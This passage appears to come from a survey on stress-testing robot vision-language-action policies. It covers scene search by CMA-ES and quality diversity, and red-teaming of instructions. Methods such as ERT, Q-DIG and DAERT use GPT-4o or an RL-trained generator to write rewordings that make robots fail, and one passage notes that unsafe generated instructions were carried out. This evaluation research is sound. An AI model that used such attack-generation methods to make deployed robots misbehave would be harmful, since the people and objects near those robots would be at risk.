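The designer's habits also shape the prompts. RoboLab's scene prompt includes instructions to put fruit in bowls and food on plates, and to use odd angles such as 47° so that objects don't all line up with the table. SceneSmith's agents also tended to place things too regularly, exactly 1.0 m from a wall or turned by exactly 90°, so the program now adds random noise of about 1 cm to the positions of small objects and about 3 cm to those of furniture. In both cases, a person had to notice what the model was leaving out before anyone could correct it, and fixed lists have the same weakness.

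The emphasis on realism may be a more serious problem for stress testing. SceneSmith's critic marks down unnatural arrangements, and the orchestrator can undo changes that lower the score. This is sensible for furnishing a room, but it works against odd but possible scenes, such as a cup on the floor. One of the four SceneSmith tasks does involve a cup on the floor, but a person asked for it.

The model sometimes uses only some of the options available to it. For any one scene, RoboLab's generated tasks covered 88% of the objects that a robot could move, but only 29% of the available success predicates. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model uses only a few reliable predicates. SceneSmith's evaluator avoids this limit because it needs no predicates.

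Automation produces more scenes with less work, although a person can also assemble a RoboLab scene by hand in minutes. It is still unclear whether model-written tests reveal different failures than hand-written ones, because none of these studies compares the same policy's failures on both. The three systems also build their scenes before the policy runs, so a failure in one scene doesn't affect which scene comes next.

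## Searching scene parameters for failures by numerical optimisation

A search algorithm runs the policy on a few scenes, checks where the policy failed, and uses the results to choose the next few scenes. This can help because failures can be too rare to find by chance or by guessing, and they tend to occur in similar scenes, so one failure suggests where to look for others.

### How often random scenes miss a failure

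Suppose a policy fails in 1% of the possible scenes. The chance that 100 random scenes miss every failure is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

It takes about 300 scenes to cut this chance to 5%. If the policy fails in only 0.1% of scenes, it takes about 3,000.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for rare failures in a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. The finished version fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a tester could easily have concluded that it never fell. They used records from earlier in its training, when it fell more often, to train a network that predicts falls from the starting pose. They then drew many poses, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell, which took a median of 33 attempts. The method assumes that the finished version fails in roughly the same situations as the earlier ones.

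Today's VLAs often fail once a scene changes, which limits how much a search can gain. If a random scene causes a failure with probability r, even a perfect search can find at most 1/r times as many failures as random sampling in the same number of rollouts. That is a hundred times as many when r is 1%, but less than three times as many when r is 36%. For a policy that fails so often, finding different kinds of failure matters more than finding a larger number of them.

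### How CMA-ES moves towards failures

Most of these searches use the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, which Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains in full. It needs only a score for each scene, so the policy can stay a black box. CMA-ES draws scenes from a bell-shaped cloud of possibilities:

θ ~ m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and the matrix C gives its shape. Each round has four steps:

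1. Draw a batch of scenes from the cloud.
2. Run the policy in each scene and rank the scenes by failure rate.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the top-ranked scenes, often about half the batch.
4. Stretch the cloud in the directions that produced high ranks, and adjust its size.

The fourth step helps find failures that need two changes together. If the policy struggles most when the bowl is further left and the camera is higher, the top-ranked scenes will tend to have both changes. CMA-ES then stretches its sampling distribution in that combined direction, so the next batch contains more scenes with both.

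*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) used CMA-ES on the LIBERO tasks to search separately over the orientation of important objects, the position and strength of a light, and the position of a picture, such as a barcode, on the table. Pass or fail alone gives a search little guidance, so the score also measured how far each action differed from the policy's usual one. A different movement can still succeed, so the score included a large bonus whenever the task failed. The table shows average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites under random changes and under the changes the search found.

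| Policy | Standard scenes | Turned objects | Changed light | Picture on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% → 88% | 12.5% → 34.5% | 14.3% → 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

A search can also provide evidence that a policy is robust. π0.5 failed only 12% of the time under the worst lighting that CMA-ES found, which is better evidence of robustness than its 5% failure rate under random lighting.

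The high figures for turned objects are harder to interpret because objects could take any orientation, including tipped over, and the search rewarded every failure, whether or not the robot could have completed the task.

The same experiments give good evidence that failures cluster. In the Spatial suite, π0.5 failed 98% of the time with object orientations drawn from the distribution the search found. Making that distribution ten times as wide lowered the failure rate to 18%, the same as for random orientations. If failures had been spread evenly, widening the distribution would not have changed the rate.

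### Quality diversity

CMA-ES keeps moving towards the highest score, so it tends to converge on one solution. This suits an engineer who wants the single best design, but a tester learns little from many versions of the same failure. Quality diversity methods instead keep the highest-scoring example found in each of many different regions.

*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) illustrates the difference between ordinary optimisation and quality diversity with a search for pictures of Tom Cruise. An ordinary optimiser returns the one picture that looks most like him, while a quality diversity method returns many pictures that look like him but vary in age and hair length.

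To use this for testing, a researcher has to choose some measures that describe what kind of scene each one is, such as how crowded the table is. The program divides the range of these measures into cells and tries to maximise:

the sum, over all cells, of the highest failure rate found in that cell

The simplest algorithm that keeps only the hardest scene found in each cell is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It picks a stored scene at random, changes it slightly, and tests the result. It stores the new scene if its cell is empty or if it scores higher for difficulty than the scene already there.

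*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) explains why random sampling doesn't reliably produce varied scenes. When a program places several objects independently, the average distance between them is nearly always close to its typical value. For example, five objects placed at random on a table all land in the same quarter of it in only one scene in 256, on average, so a tester interested in crowded tables would see about three in 800 scenes.

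Nikolaidis also shows that a full set of cells lets a designer see where a system is weak and where a thorough search found nothing wrong. In one study, a person steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object the person wanted. The two measures were the distance between the objects and the amount of noise in the person's steering. When the objects were far enough apart, the search found no timeouts, however noisy the steering. When they were closer, it found layouts where the robot failed even with almost perfect steering.

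### Q-DEG, step by step

Zhao and colleagues applied quality diversity to VLAs with a method called Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation (Q-DEG). They sort scenes by the policy's activations, the numbers inside the network just before it produces an action, rather than by measures they choose themselves, such as crowding. Two scenes count as different if they produce different activations.

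Each round works like this:

1. **Draw.** CMA-ES draws eight scenes, each a list of 25 numbers. The first cloud is centred on the standard scene.
2. **Repair.** A second optimiser fixes any scene that no longer fits the instruction. The program later subtracts the size of this repair from the scene's score, which steers CMA-ES away from broken scenes.
3. **Run.** Four rollouts of each scene give its failure rate F, which the program sets to zero if all four fail.
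4. **Sort.** The program records the activations at the start of each attempt and averages them. Depending on the policy, this gives between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces them to two. Those two numbers place the scene in a grid of 100 by 100 cells.
5. **Score.** Each cell has a threshold t, which starts at zero. Apart from the repair penalty, the scene's score is F − t. The program then raises the threshold a little.
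6. **Update.** CMA-ES moves its cloud towards the scenes with high scores. If no scene in the batch scores above zero, it restarts from the hardest scene in a randomly chosen occupied cell.

The threshold is what pushes the search into new regions. After each scene, its cell's threshold changes as follows:

t ← 0.9 t + 0.1 × max(F, t)

Suppose the search keeps finding scenes in one cell that fail three times out of four. The first scores 0.75, the second 0.675, the third about 0.61 and the fifth 0.49. A scene that fails half the time would score 0.5 in an empty cell, so by then CMA-ES can get higher scores by searching other cells.

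Raising the threshold gradually, rather than straight to the best failure rate found so far, gives the search time to explore a promising region. Fontaine and Nikolaidis illustrate this with five finds in one cell, each worth 100. If the threshold moves halfway each time, the finds score 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. If it moves all the way, they score 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the search leaves the region almost immediately. The gradual rule is especially useful here because four rollouts allow so few different failure rates that many scenes would otherwise tie.

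Sorting by activations has drawbacks. The two numbers keep only about half of the variation in the activations. They also come from the start of the rollout, so two scenes that begin alike but fail differently later may share a cell. The grid's axes have no plain meaning, so nobody can read the grid the way a designer can read the joystick map.

#### The 3,200-rollout comparison

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with three other methods on π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Each method had 3,200 rollouts per policy, enough for 800 scenes, and they ran each comparison three times. They counted a scene as usable if the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once.

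The first random method stayed close to the standard scenes, which were too easy for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The second sampled uniformly from the full allowed ranges, which made most scenes too hard. It found an average of 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. With random sampling, a tester would need to find a different intermediate range for each policy, whereas a search adapts to the policy being tested.

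The third method was plain CMA-ES, whose only objective was to maximise failures. It found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but they clustered around a few configurations. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied for all three policies, according to a separate image model that compared pictures of the scenes and played no part in the search. For π0.5, the hardest of the three to make fail, Q-DEG also found more usable scenes than plain CMA-ES. Zhao and colleagues think the varied scenes were intermediate steps towards unusual failures that the search would miss if it only maximised failures.

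If an optimiser is rewarded only for finding failures, it will keep returning to the ones it has already found. Repetition is therefore a problem for numerical search as well as for generators that depend on someone's imagination.

After each policy was retrained on its own successes in Q-DEG's scenes, average success across the standard tasks and three held-out sets of altered scenes rose from 52% to 56% for π0-FAST, from 61% to 79% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 67% to 81% for π0.5. Success on the standard tasks alone fell by two to seven percentage points.

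### Scenes that always fail

Q-DEG gives a score of zero to scenes where the policy always fails. This suits Zhao and colleagues, who need successful rollouts for retraining, but it filters out feasible tasks that the policy can't do at all along with the impossible ones.

The rule affects more than those extreme cases. If a scene's true failure rate is p, all four rollouts fail with probability p⁴, and the rule turns what would have been a score of 1 into 0. Before any threshold or repair penalty, the average score is therefore:

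p − p⁴

| True failure rate | Chance that all four rollouts fail | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.8% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 63% | 16% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average score peaks at a failure rate of about 63%. A scene in which the policy fails 90% of the time scores lower, on average, than one in which it fails 30% of the time. Q-DEG therefore searches for scenes in which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A tester who wants the feasible scenes with the highest failure rates would need a different scoring rule.

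The uniform-sampling results suggest that the rule can exclude many failures in feasible scenes. π0.5 had both successes and failures in 179 of its 800 scenes, so at least 22% of scenes drawn from those ranges must be feasible. π0-FAST had no usable scenes from the same ranges because it failed so consistently. The rule probably excluded more than a hundred feasible scenes in which π0-FAST failed every attempt.

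A tester could instead set aside the scenes that always fail and check them another way, for example by having a stronger policy or a scripted expert attempt them with the same arm. This requires extra rollouts only for those scenes.

### FATE-VLA: predicting the next failure

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to choose scenes. It starts with adaptive random testing, an older technique that generates several candidate scenes and runs the one least like any scene already tested. Once the tests have produced at least one success and one failure, FATE-VLA trains the classifier to predict in which scenes the policy will fail, and retrains it after every test. The classifier is either a single decision tree or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees.

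The sorting algorithm, one of two, orders the candidates by distance from past scenes, furthest first, and runs the first one for which the classifier predicts a failure. If the classifier predicts no failures, the algorithm runs the furthest candidate.

The weighted algorithm draws some of its candidates from near known failures and gives each candidate a score:

score = α × p + (1 − α) × d

Here p is the predicted probability of failure, and d is the distance from past scenes on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight α is the share of the test budget already used, up to a maximum of 0.85. Suppose one candidate scene has p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, and another has p = 0.3 and d = 0.9. When a quarter of the budget has been used, the first scores 0.375 and the second 0.75, so the less familiar scene is preferred. By three quarters, the scores are 0.725 and 0.45, and the scene more likely to cause a failure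 is preferred.

The experiment tested only one task, picking up an object in the SimplerEnv simulator. There were seven possible objects: a can, a bottle, an eggplant, a carrot, an apple, a spoon and a sponge. The algorithms could change the object, its position and its orientation. Kanwal and colleagues chose this task because the policies were best at it, which should make failures harder to find. They ran each method ten times on each policy, with 200 tests per run. The table shows the median failure rates when both algorithms used random forests.

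| Policy | Random scenes | Least familiar scene | Sorting algorithm | Weighted algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

For GR00T N1.6, the success rate fell from 64.4% in random scenes to 34.7% in scenes chosen by the sorting algorithm. In 200 tests, that is about 131 failures instead of 71. As with Q-DEG, the lower success rate partly reflects how well the search picked hard scenes. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so a search could add few failures.

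Choosing unfamiliar scenes without a classifier raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 points, so nearly all of the gain came from learning where the policy had failed before.

The classifier also caused some clustering. For GR00T N1.6, the sorting algorithm found the most failures, but on fewer kinds of object. In a typical run it found failures on about 85% of the seven objects, compared with 96% for random testing. The weighted algorithm, which always gives some weight to distance, reached 97%. Its failure rate was only 2.5 points lower than the sorting algorithm's, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for missing fewer objects.

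The policy attempts each scene only once, so the classifier can't distinguish an unlucky rollout from an impossible position. The space covers only seven objects and one task, so testing a plain grid of positions might have revealed much of the same pattern. The results show that failures are predictable in this small space, but they don't yet show that the method would work in a cluttered kitchen.

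### Searching over the shape of an object

Search can also vary properties of a scene that people would find hard to list. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail. They choose some points on the object's 3D model to move and others to hold still, and a program bends the surface smoothly to fit. They test many bent versions in simulation, keep the ones on which the robot succeeds least often, vary those further, and repeat.

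The policies in this study were specialised programs for grasping, opening drawers and inserting plugs, not VLAs. For 22 household objects, the search cut a grasping program's success rate by an average of 76% of its original value. In a physical test, a real arm inserted the normal plug in 90% of attempts, but two 3D-printed bent plugs in only 22.5% and 55%.

After more training in simulation on the first bent plug, the policy inserted the real one 90% of the time, so the task it had originally failed was feasible. Retraining is a slow way to prove feasibility, but it could show whether a scene that a policy always fails is feasible.

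### Objects and events outside the parameters

The main objection to numerical search is that it can't introduce an object or event that its parameters don't cover, such as a cloth over the bowl in Q-DEG or an eighth object in FATE-VLA. Q-DEG also keeps the instruction fixed, although a related method, Q-DIG, searches over wordings instead. Fixed lists and probabilistic programs have the same limit, but it is easier to overlook in a search, because exploring 25 numbers thoroughly can give the impression that the search has covered the full variety of kitchens.

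Adding more parameters helps only up to a point. With 25 parameters, the matrix that shapes the CMA-ES cloud holds 325 separate numbers. With 250, it would hold 31,375, and the algorithm would need far more rollouts to estimate them well. The grid grows even faster as measures are added. Q-DEG's two measures give 10,000 cells, of which 800 scenes can fill at most 8%. A third measure would give a million cells.

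One reply is to search the inputs of a generative model instead of the properties of a scene. Nikolaidis describes doing this for the video game *Super Mario*, with a network trained on human-designed levels that turns a short list of numbers into a complete level. Changing those numbers can add enemies, remove platforms or rearrange the whole level, and an optimiser can repair levels that nobody could finish. A similar network for kitchens might well produce a cloth over a bowl, provided its training examples included something like it, so the search would be limited by the training data instead of a list of scene properties.

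Another approach is to let a language model choose what to vary and let the search find the values. Goel and colleagues tested this on the grasping program by asking GPT-4o to choose which points on each object to move. The table shows the average drop in success rate as a share of the original rate.

| Who chose the points | Random changes | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from a set of candidates | 63.3% | 68.4% |
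| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 76.3% |

The language model and the optimiser together did better than either alone, which suggests that they are good at different parts of the job. But in the drawer task, success fell by 98.9% when people picked the points and by only 61.9% when the model did. The model also struggled with parts such as USB connectors. Here it could choose only among points on an object already in the scene. The comparisons for Q-DEG and FATE-VLA included only random and numerical methods, so they don't show how either would do against a language model with the same number of rollouts.

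## Rewording instructions to test whether a policy follows them

Rewording the instruction is the most direct way for a language model to generate tests. The scene stays the same, so the tester doesn't need new objects, simulator work or another success predicate. The tester can run the original and reworded instructions from the same starting positions, and if the success rate falls, the wording is the likely cause. People can also check whether the two instructions describe the same task by reading them, which is much easier than checking simulation code.

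A policy can fail to follow instructions in two ways. It may fail on a faithful paraphrase; for example, it may open a drawer when told to "open the drawer" but not when told to pull the handle. Or it may ignore the instruction and do whatever it learned to do in that scene. OpenVLA-OFT ignored instructions on LIBERO-Plus, so paraphrasing them had little effect on its performance. To detect this second failure, a tester has to ask for a different task in the same scene.

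### Embodied Red Teaming

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, introduced a method they call ERT. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. They made four demands on the instructions:

- **Grounded:** the instruction fits the objects in the scene.
- **Feasible:** the robot can do the task there and has trained on it.
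- **Hard:** the robot fails.
- **Diverse:** the instructions differ from one another.

GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a terse task name, such as `turn_off_light`. It needs the picture because "Pick up the stuff on the table" is a fair way to ask for a can only if nothing else is on the table. The prompt tells GPT-4o to act as a quality assurance engineer and write instructions that describe the task correctly, resemble what users would say, and challenge the robot. Each round has four steps:

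1. GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions.
2. A program converts every instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keeps the set whose members differ most.
3. The robot attempts each instruction, and the simulator's success predicate scores the result.
4. The program adds the instructions that failed to the next prompt as examples, so that GPT-4o writes more like them.

The table shows how much success fell. 3D-Diffuser is a fairly small policy trained separately for each benchmark, while OpenVLA is a VLA with about 7 billion parameters.

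| Policy | Test | Original instructions | ERT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser | CALVIN, 27 tasks | 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser | RLBench, 18 tasks | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA | SimplerEnv, picking up a Coke can | 76% | 30.8% |

People wrote CALVIN's training instructions, while RLBench's come from templates. Karnik and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why performance collapsed almost completely on RLBench. This is plausible, though the benchmarks also differ in their tasks.

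A baseline in which GPT-4o simply rephrased CALVIN's own instructions lowered 3D-Diffuser's success rate to 66.9%. ERT's instructions were harder even before any feedback, perhaps because GPT-4o never saw the originals and so was less likely to stay close to them. Many of ERT's instructions also caused another policy, GR-1, to fail, although the feedback had come only from 3D-Diffuser's failures.

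The average for OpenVLA is more reliable than the individual examples. OpenVLA picked up the can when told to "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface", but not when told to lift it without knocking it over. Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in such failures. However, they paired each instruction with only one starting position, and OpenVLA fails about a quarter of the time even with the original wording, so some of the listed failures would probably have happened without the rewording.

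GPT-4o also wrote unsafe and harmless instructions. 3D-Diffuser carried out some of the unsafe ones and knocked objects off the table. It also knocked objects off the table after harmless requests, such as turning a blue object by 10 degrees while keeping it in place.

### Eight styles of wording in Q-DIG

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with quality diversity, a search that keeps the strongest example from each of many regions. In this method, called Q-DIG, the regions are eight styles of wording. Five come from the failures that Karnik and colleagues described, and Srikanth and colleagues added the last three in the table after looking at other instructions that caused failures. The examples in the table are illustrative.

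| Style | "Put the bowl on the plate" in this style |
|---|---|
| Step by step | Find the bowl, grip it, lift it, then set it on the plate |
| Uncommon vocabulary | Deposit the vessel upon the dish |
| Addressed to a human | Take the bowl in your hand and put it on the plate |
| Adverbs | Carefully put the bowl on the plate |
| Unnecessary detail about the action | Hold the bowl by its rim and put it on the plate |
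| Wordy | Please see to it that the bowl ends up resting on the plate |
| Casual | Hey buddy, stick that bowl on the plate |
| References to other senses | Put the bowl on the plate until you hear it touch |

The search starts from the original instruction. In each round, GPT-4o receives a stored instruction, a picture of the scene and a target style, and writes new versions. The policy attempts them, and a separate GPT-4o prompt decides which style each one really has. Q-DIG stores a new instruction if its style has none yet or if it scores higher than the one already there. The score is:

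p × (1 − p)

Here p is the policy's success rate with that instruction. The score peaks at 50% success and drops to zero if the policy always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose this rule to discourage instructions so strange that they no longer describe the task. But an instruction on which the policy fails 90% of the time scores 0.09, the same as one on which it fails 10% of the time. Like Q-DEG, Q-DIG therefore favours tests that the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

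The experiments used five tasks in SimplerEnv and the ten in LIBERO's Goal suite. All the Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the image doesn't identify the task. Srikanth and colleagues tried other LIBERO suites, but found that policies could solve them from the images alone. The table shows success rates on the Goal suite. For each generator, the test used two instructions per task that the policies had not trained on, with 50 attempts at each.

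| Policy | Original | Simple rephrasing | ERT | Q-DIG | Q-DIG, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 88.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 73.4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0% | 28.2% | 18.1% | 33.7% | 55.1% |

ERT's instructions were harder than Q-DIG's for two of the three policies, which is unsurprising given the scoring rule. Q-DIG covered far more of the eight styles, reaching 97% of them on the Goal suite, against 32.5% for ERT and 36% for simple rephrasing. But only Q-DIG aimed at those styles, so this comparison was bound to favour it. The three methods were about equally varied on BLEU, a general measure of how many phrases the instructions share.

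For the last column, the researchers attached Q-DIG's instructions to existing demonstrations and retrained each policy, without recording new demonstrations. In a physical test, an arm given one of the instructions never managed to push a Coke can. After similar retraining on data that did not include that instruction, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts. This shows that the task was physically possible, but not that the instruction was clear, because a policy can learn to connect even odd phrases with a movement.

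### DAERT and the problem of repeated attacks

ERT and Q-DIG prompt a language model without changing it. Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, instead train the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the robot fails. They point out that such generators usually settle on a few trivial patterns. Their method, DAERT, changes the value assigned to each word the generator might write next.

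As an invented example, suppose an instruction can open with "Retrieve" or "Gently", and each opening has ten possible continuations. One continuation of "Retrieve" always makes the policy fail and the other nine never do, while every continuation of "Gently" makes it fail 60% of the time. A generator that only maximises reward will converge on the one perfect continuation of "Retrieve". DAERT values an opening by the average over its continuations, as if the generator chose among them at random. "Retrieve" then gets 0.1 and "Gently" gets 0.6, so the generator opens with "Gently" more often and has ten different attacks to choose from.

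Tong and colleagues report that average success fell from 93.33% to 5.85%. The AI safety website Failure First, in a summary with the same title as the paper, attributes those figures to π0 on LIBERO and gives a fall from 76.5% to 6.25% for OpenVLA. These drops are much larger than Q-DIG's, but they don't show which method is better at finding misunderstandings, because the policies were different and Q-DIG's scoring rules out instructions that always fail.

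Failure First left out π0.5 because it completed the task even when the instruction was to take no action. Its high success rate under that instruction meant that the policy was ignoring the instruction.

### Misunderstanding the words

The clearest misunderstandings involve a plain paraphrase of a task that the policy can do. In Karnik and colleagues' CALVIN tests, 3D-Diffuser never opened the drawer when told to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", an instruction a person would easily follow. The researchers suggest that the word "yourself" caused the failure because the benchmark's instructions never address the robot as if it were human.

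*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a more controlled test, changing only the instruction while keeping the camera image, the robot's state and the random noise identical. Any difference between the two predicted movements must then come from the words. The paper measures the distance between the movements, then replaces the policy's internal features at one layer with those from the original instruction and checks how much the distance shrinks.

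In the policy VLA-Adapter, replacing the features in the last block before the action recovered 96.8% of the difference. No single layer worked this way in SmolVLA or π0.5. So when a paraphrase changes a robot's movement, the cause can be confined to a small part of the network in one policy and spread across layers in another.

### Ignoring the words

*Leap-VLA* reports the opposite problem, in which the arm moves competently but does the wrong task. The policy was told to "turn off the stove" in a scene where it had learned to turn the stove on, and in both recorded failures it turned the burner on. When it was told to put a wine bottle on the stove, it carried the bottle to the rack, as in training, in two of six recorded failures.

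The same paper lists several policies' success rates on LIBERO-PRO with reworded instructions and with instructions for a different task.

| Policy | Reworded instruction | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 96.8% | 6.8% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 0.8% |
| π0 | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| MolmoAct | 85.8% | 1.5% |
| Leap-VLA | 85.7% | 20.4% |

OpenVLA never completed a changed task, so its lead in the middle column doesn't show that it understands language best. Leap-VLA did worst with paraphrases and best with new tasks, perhaps because rewording can only affect a policy that uses the words in its instructions. MolmoAct did badly on both, so the pattern is far from consistent.

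A zero in the last column could also mean that the new task was too difficult. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) address this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by recording what the policy does instead. They gave policies feasible new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% of attempts and the old task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. When the researchers removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success at the new tasks across three policies doubled from 20% to 40%. Some of the failures were therefore due to the familiar object's presence, not the difficulty of the new tasks.

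Fang and colleagues also ran the standard tasks with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%. On the Goal suite both scored about 10%, which is what a policy would get by always doing the same task out of the ten. This supports Srikanth and colleagues' choice of that suite for testing paraphrases. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar problem outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks in the RoboCasa benchmark, a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with them.

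#### A word tied to a place

Some policies use the words in an instruction without connecting them to what the camera sees. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) put five objects on a simulated table and named one for the robot to grasp. They trained SmolVLA separately for each way of placing the objects and ran 100 test attempts each time. They counted how often the robot held the right object at the end, how often it grasped anything, and how often the gripper finished within 5 cm of the right object.

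| Placement | Right object grasped | Any object grasped | Gripper near the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each object in its own 4 × 6 cm area | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Areas of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Areas of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Small areas, familiar pairings of object and area | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Small areas, new pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |

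The last two rows are the most informative. In training, each object appeared in three of the five areas. The test put it in one of the other two, so every object and every area was familiar but the combination was new. SmolVLA grasped something in 31 attempts, but never the right object. If it had chosen among the five objects at random, about six of those grasps would have been correct. It seems to have learned where each named object usually was in training and gone to that area.

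The results for objects placed anywhere on the table are less clear. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that grasping skill survives better than instruction following, but SmolVLA grasped an object in only 12% of those attempts, so it had lost much of its grasping skill too. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 hardly changed its results. The task was feasible, since the specialised controllers that produced the demonstrations, which could read the objects' exact positions from the simulator, succeeded between 85% and 98% of the time.

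#### Asking for something that isn't there

A tester can also ask for an object that is missing from the scene. Leap-VLA's developers found that a version trained only on successful demonstrations still acted, grasping an unrelated plate or knocking over a bottle. They then added training examples in which the right response was to stay still, along with written reasoning about whether the scene matched the instruction. The retrained policy stayed still when the object was missing and still completed all 20 of its ordinary test attempts. Standard success predicates can't score this test because there is no task to complete, so the developers measured how much the picture changed during the rollout.

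### Does the rewrite still describe the task?

The main weakness of these methods is that a rewrite may change the task, and a policy that obeys it will then fail the original success predicate. Karnik and colleagues say that all their listed Coke-can instructions describe the task accurately. But one instruction that OpenVLA failed on was only to approach the table and reach for the middle of the can, so a robot that followed it exactly would not have picked anything up.

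The paper's list of the hardest CALVIN instructions has a worse case. For the task of pushing an object into a drawer, it gives "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", which doesn't mention pushing. Elsewhere the paper assigns this sentence to the drawer-opening task, so it may be in the wrong row. If the test really used it for pushing, the 7.29% success rate is weak evidence about how well the policy understands instructions.

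Each method has its own safeguards, which the table compares.

| Method | Check on the meaning | Check on whether people would say it |
|---|---|---|
| ERT | The prompt includes a picture and asks for a correct description | The prompt asks for wording like a user's |
| Q-DIG | GPT-4o sees the scene, and the score rejects instructions that always fail | 40 people ranked and rated the wording |
| DAERT | A sentence-similarity model compares the rewrite with the original | The program rejects badly formatted text and anything over 50 words |

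ERT relies entirely on GPT-4o following the prompt. Q-DIG's score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time, which helps screen out some bad rewrites, since an instruction that changes the task will often make the policy fail every time. But a policy that partly ignores the instruction may still complete the original task half the time, and the misleading instruction then gets the highest possible score.

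Failure First reports that DAERT counts a rewrite as a failed attack if the similarity model scores it below 0.6. This is the only one of the three checks that compares the rewrite directly with the original instruction, but it uses only their text. It can't determine whether "the stuff on the table" means the can, and it could give a high score to "turn on the stove" and "turn off the stove", which differ by one word. A vision-language model or a person looking at the scene would catch both problems more reliably.

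DAERT's rewrites also tend to add requirements. In an example from *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, Promptfoo's catalogue entry about the attack, "Put the black bowl on the plate" becomes an instruction to align the bowl precisely over the plate and lower it "without disturbing any other objects on the table". This is a harder task, but the usual predicate checks only whether the bowl is on the plate. A robot that never gets the bowl onto the plate has failed both versions, so the failure still counts unless the extra care made the robot run out of time. Rewrites that omit or replace part of the task are a more serious problem than those that add to it.

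#### What people would actually say

Only the Q-DIG study asked outsiders about the wording. It showed 40 people pictures of the start and end of five tasks, with one instruction from each method. Participants ranked the instructions from most to least human-like, giving Q-DIG an average rank of 1.67, simple rephrasing 2.10 and ERT 2.24. On a seven-point scale, they rated Q-DIG's instructions about one point higher than ERT's, but not significantly higher than simple rephrasings. The study didn't ask participants whether the instructions described the same task, so its results are evidence that the wording is natural, but not that it is accurate.

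An instruction can also come first of three without being natural. Srikanth and colleagues' opening example is "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", which few people would say about a Coke can. It is also vaguer than the original "push coke can", because a robot could satisfy it by pressing on the can without moving it.

Karnik and colleagues argue that unusual wordings still matter because users can't know in advance which ones will fail. Some of the failures they found involve ordinary requests, such as "Pick up the blue cube from the surface". That is a good reason to test widely, but not to treat the failure rate on a generator's hardest sentences as the rate users would see.

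The choice of paraphrases also affects which policy looks best. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim et al., 2026) measures a paraphrase's difficulty using its meaning and grammar. When Wang and colleagues ran the six policies from *IndustrialVLA-Bench* on the LIBERO-Para instructions, success ranged from 51.16% to 82.24%. The policy with the best overall score on LIBERO-Plus, where language is one of seven factors, came fourth. Wang and colleagues warn that any single score for "language robustness" would depend heavily on how the paraphrases were written.

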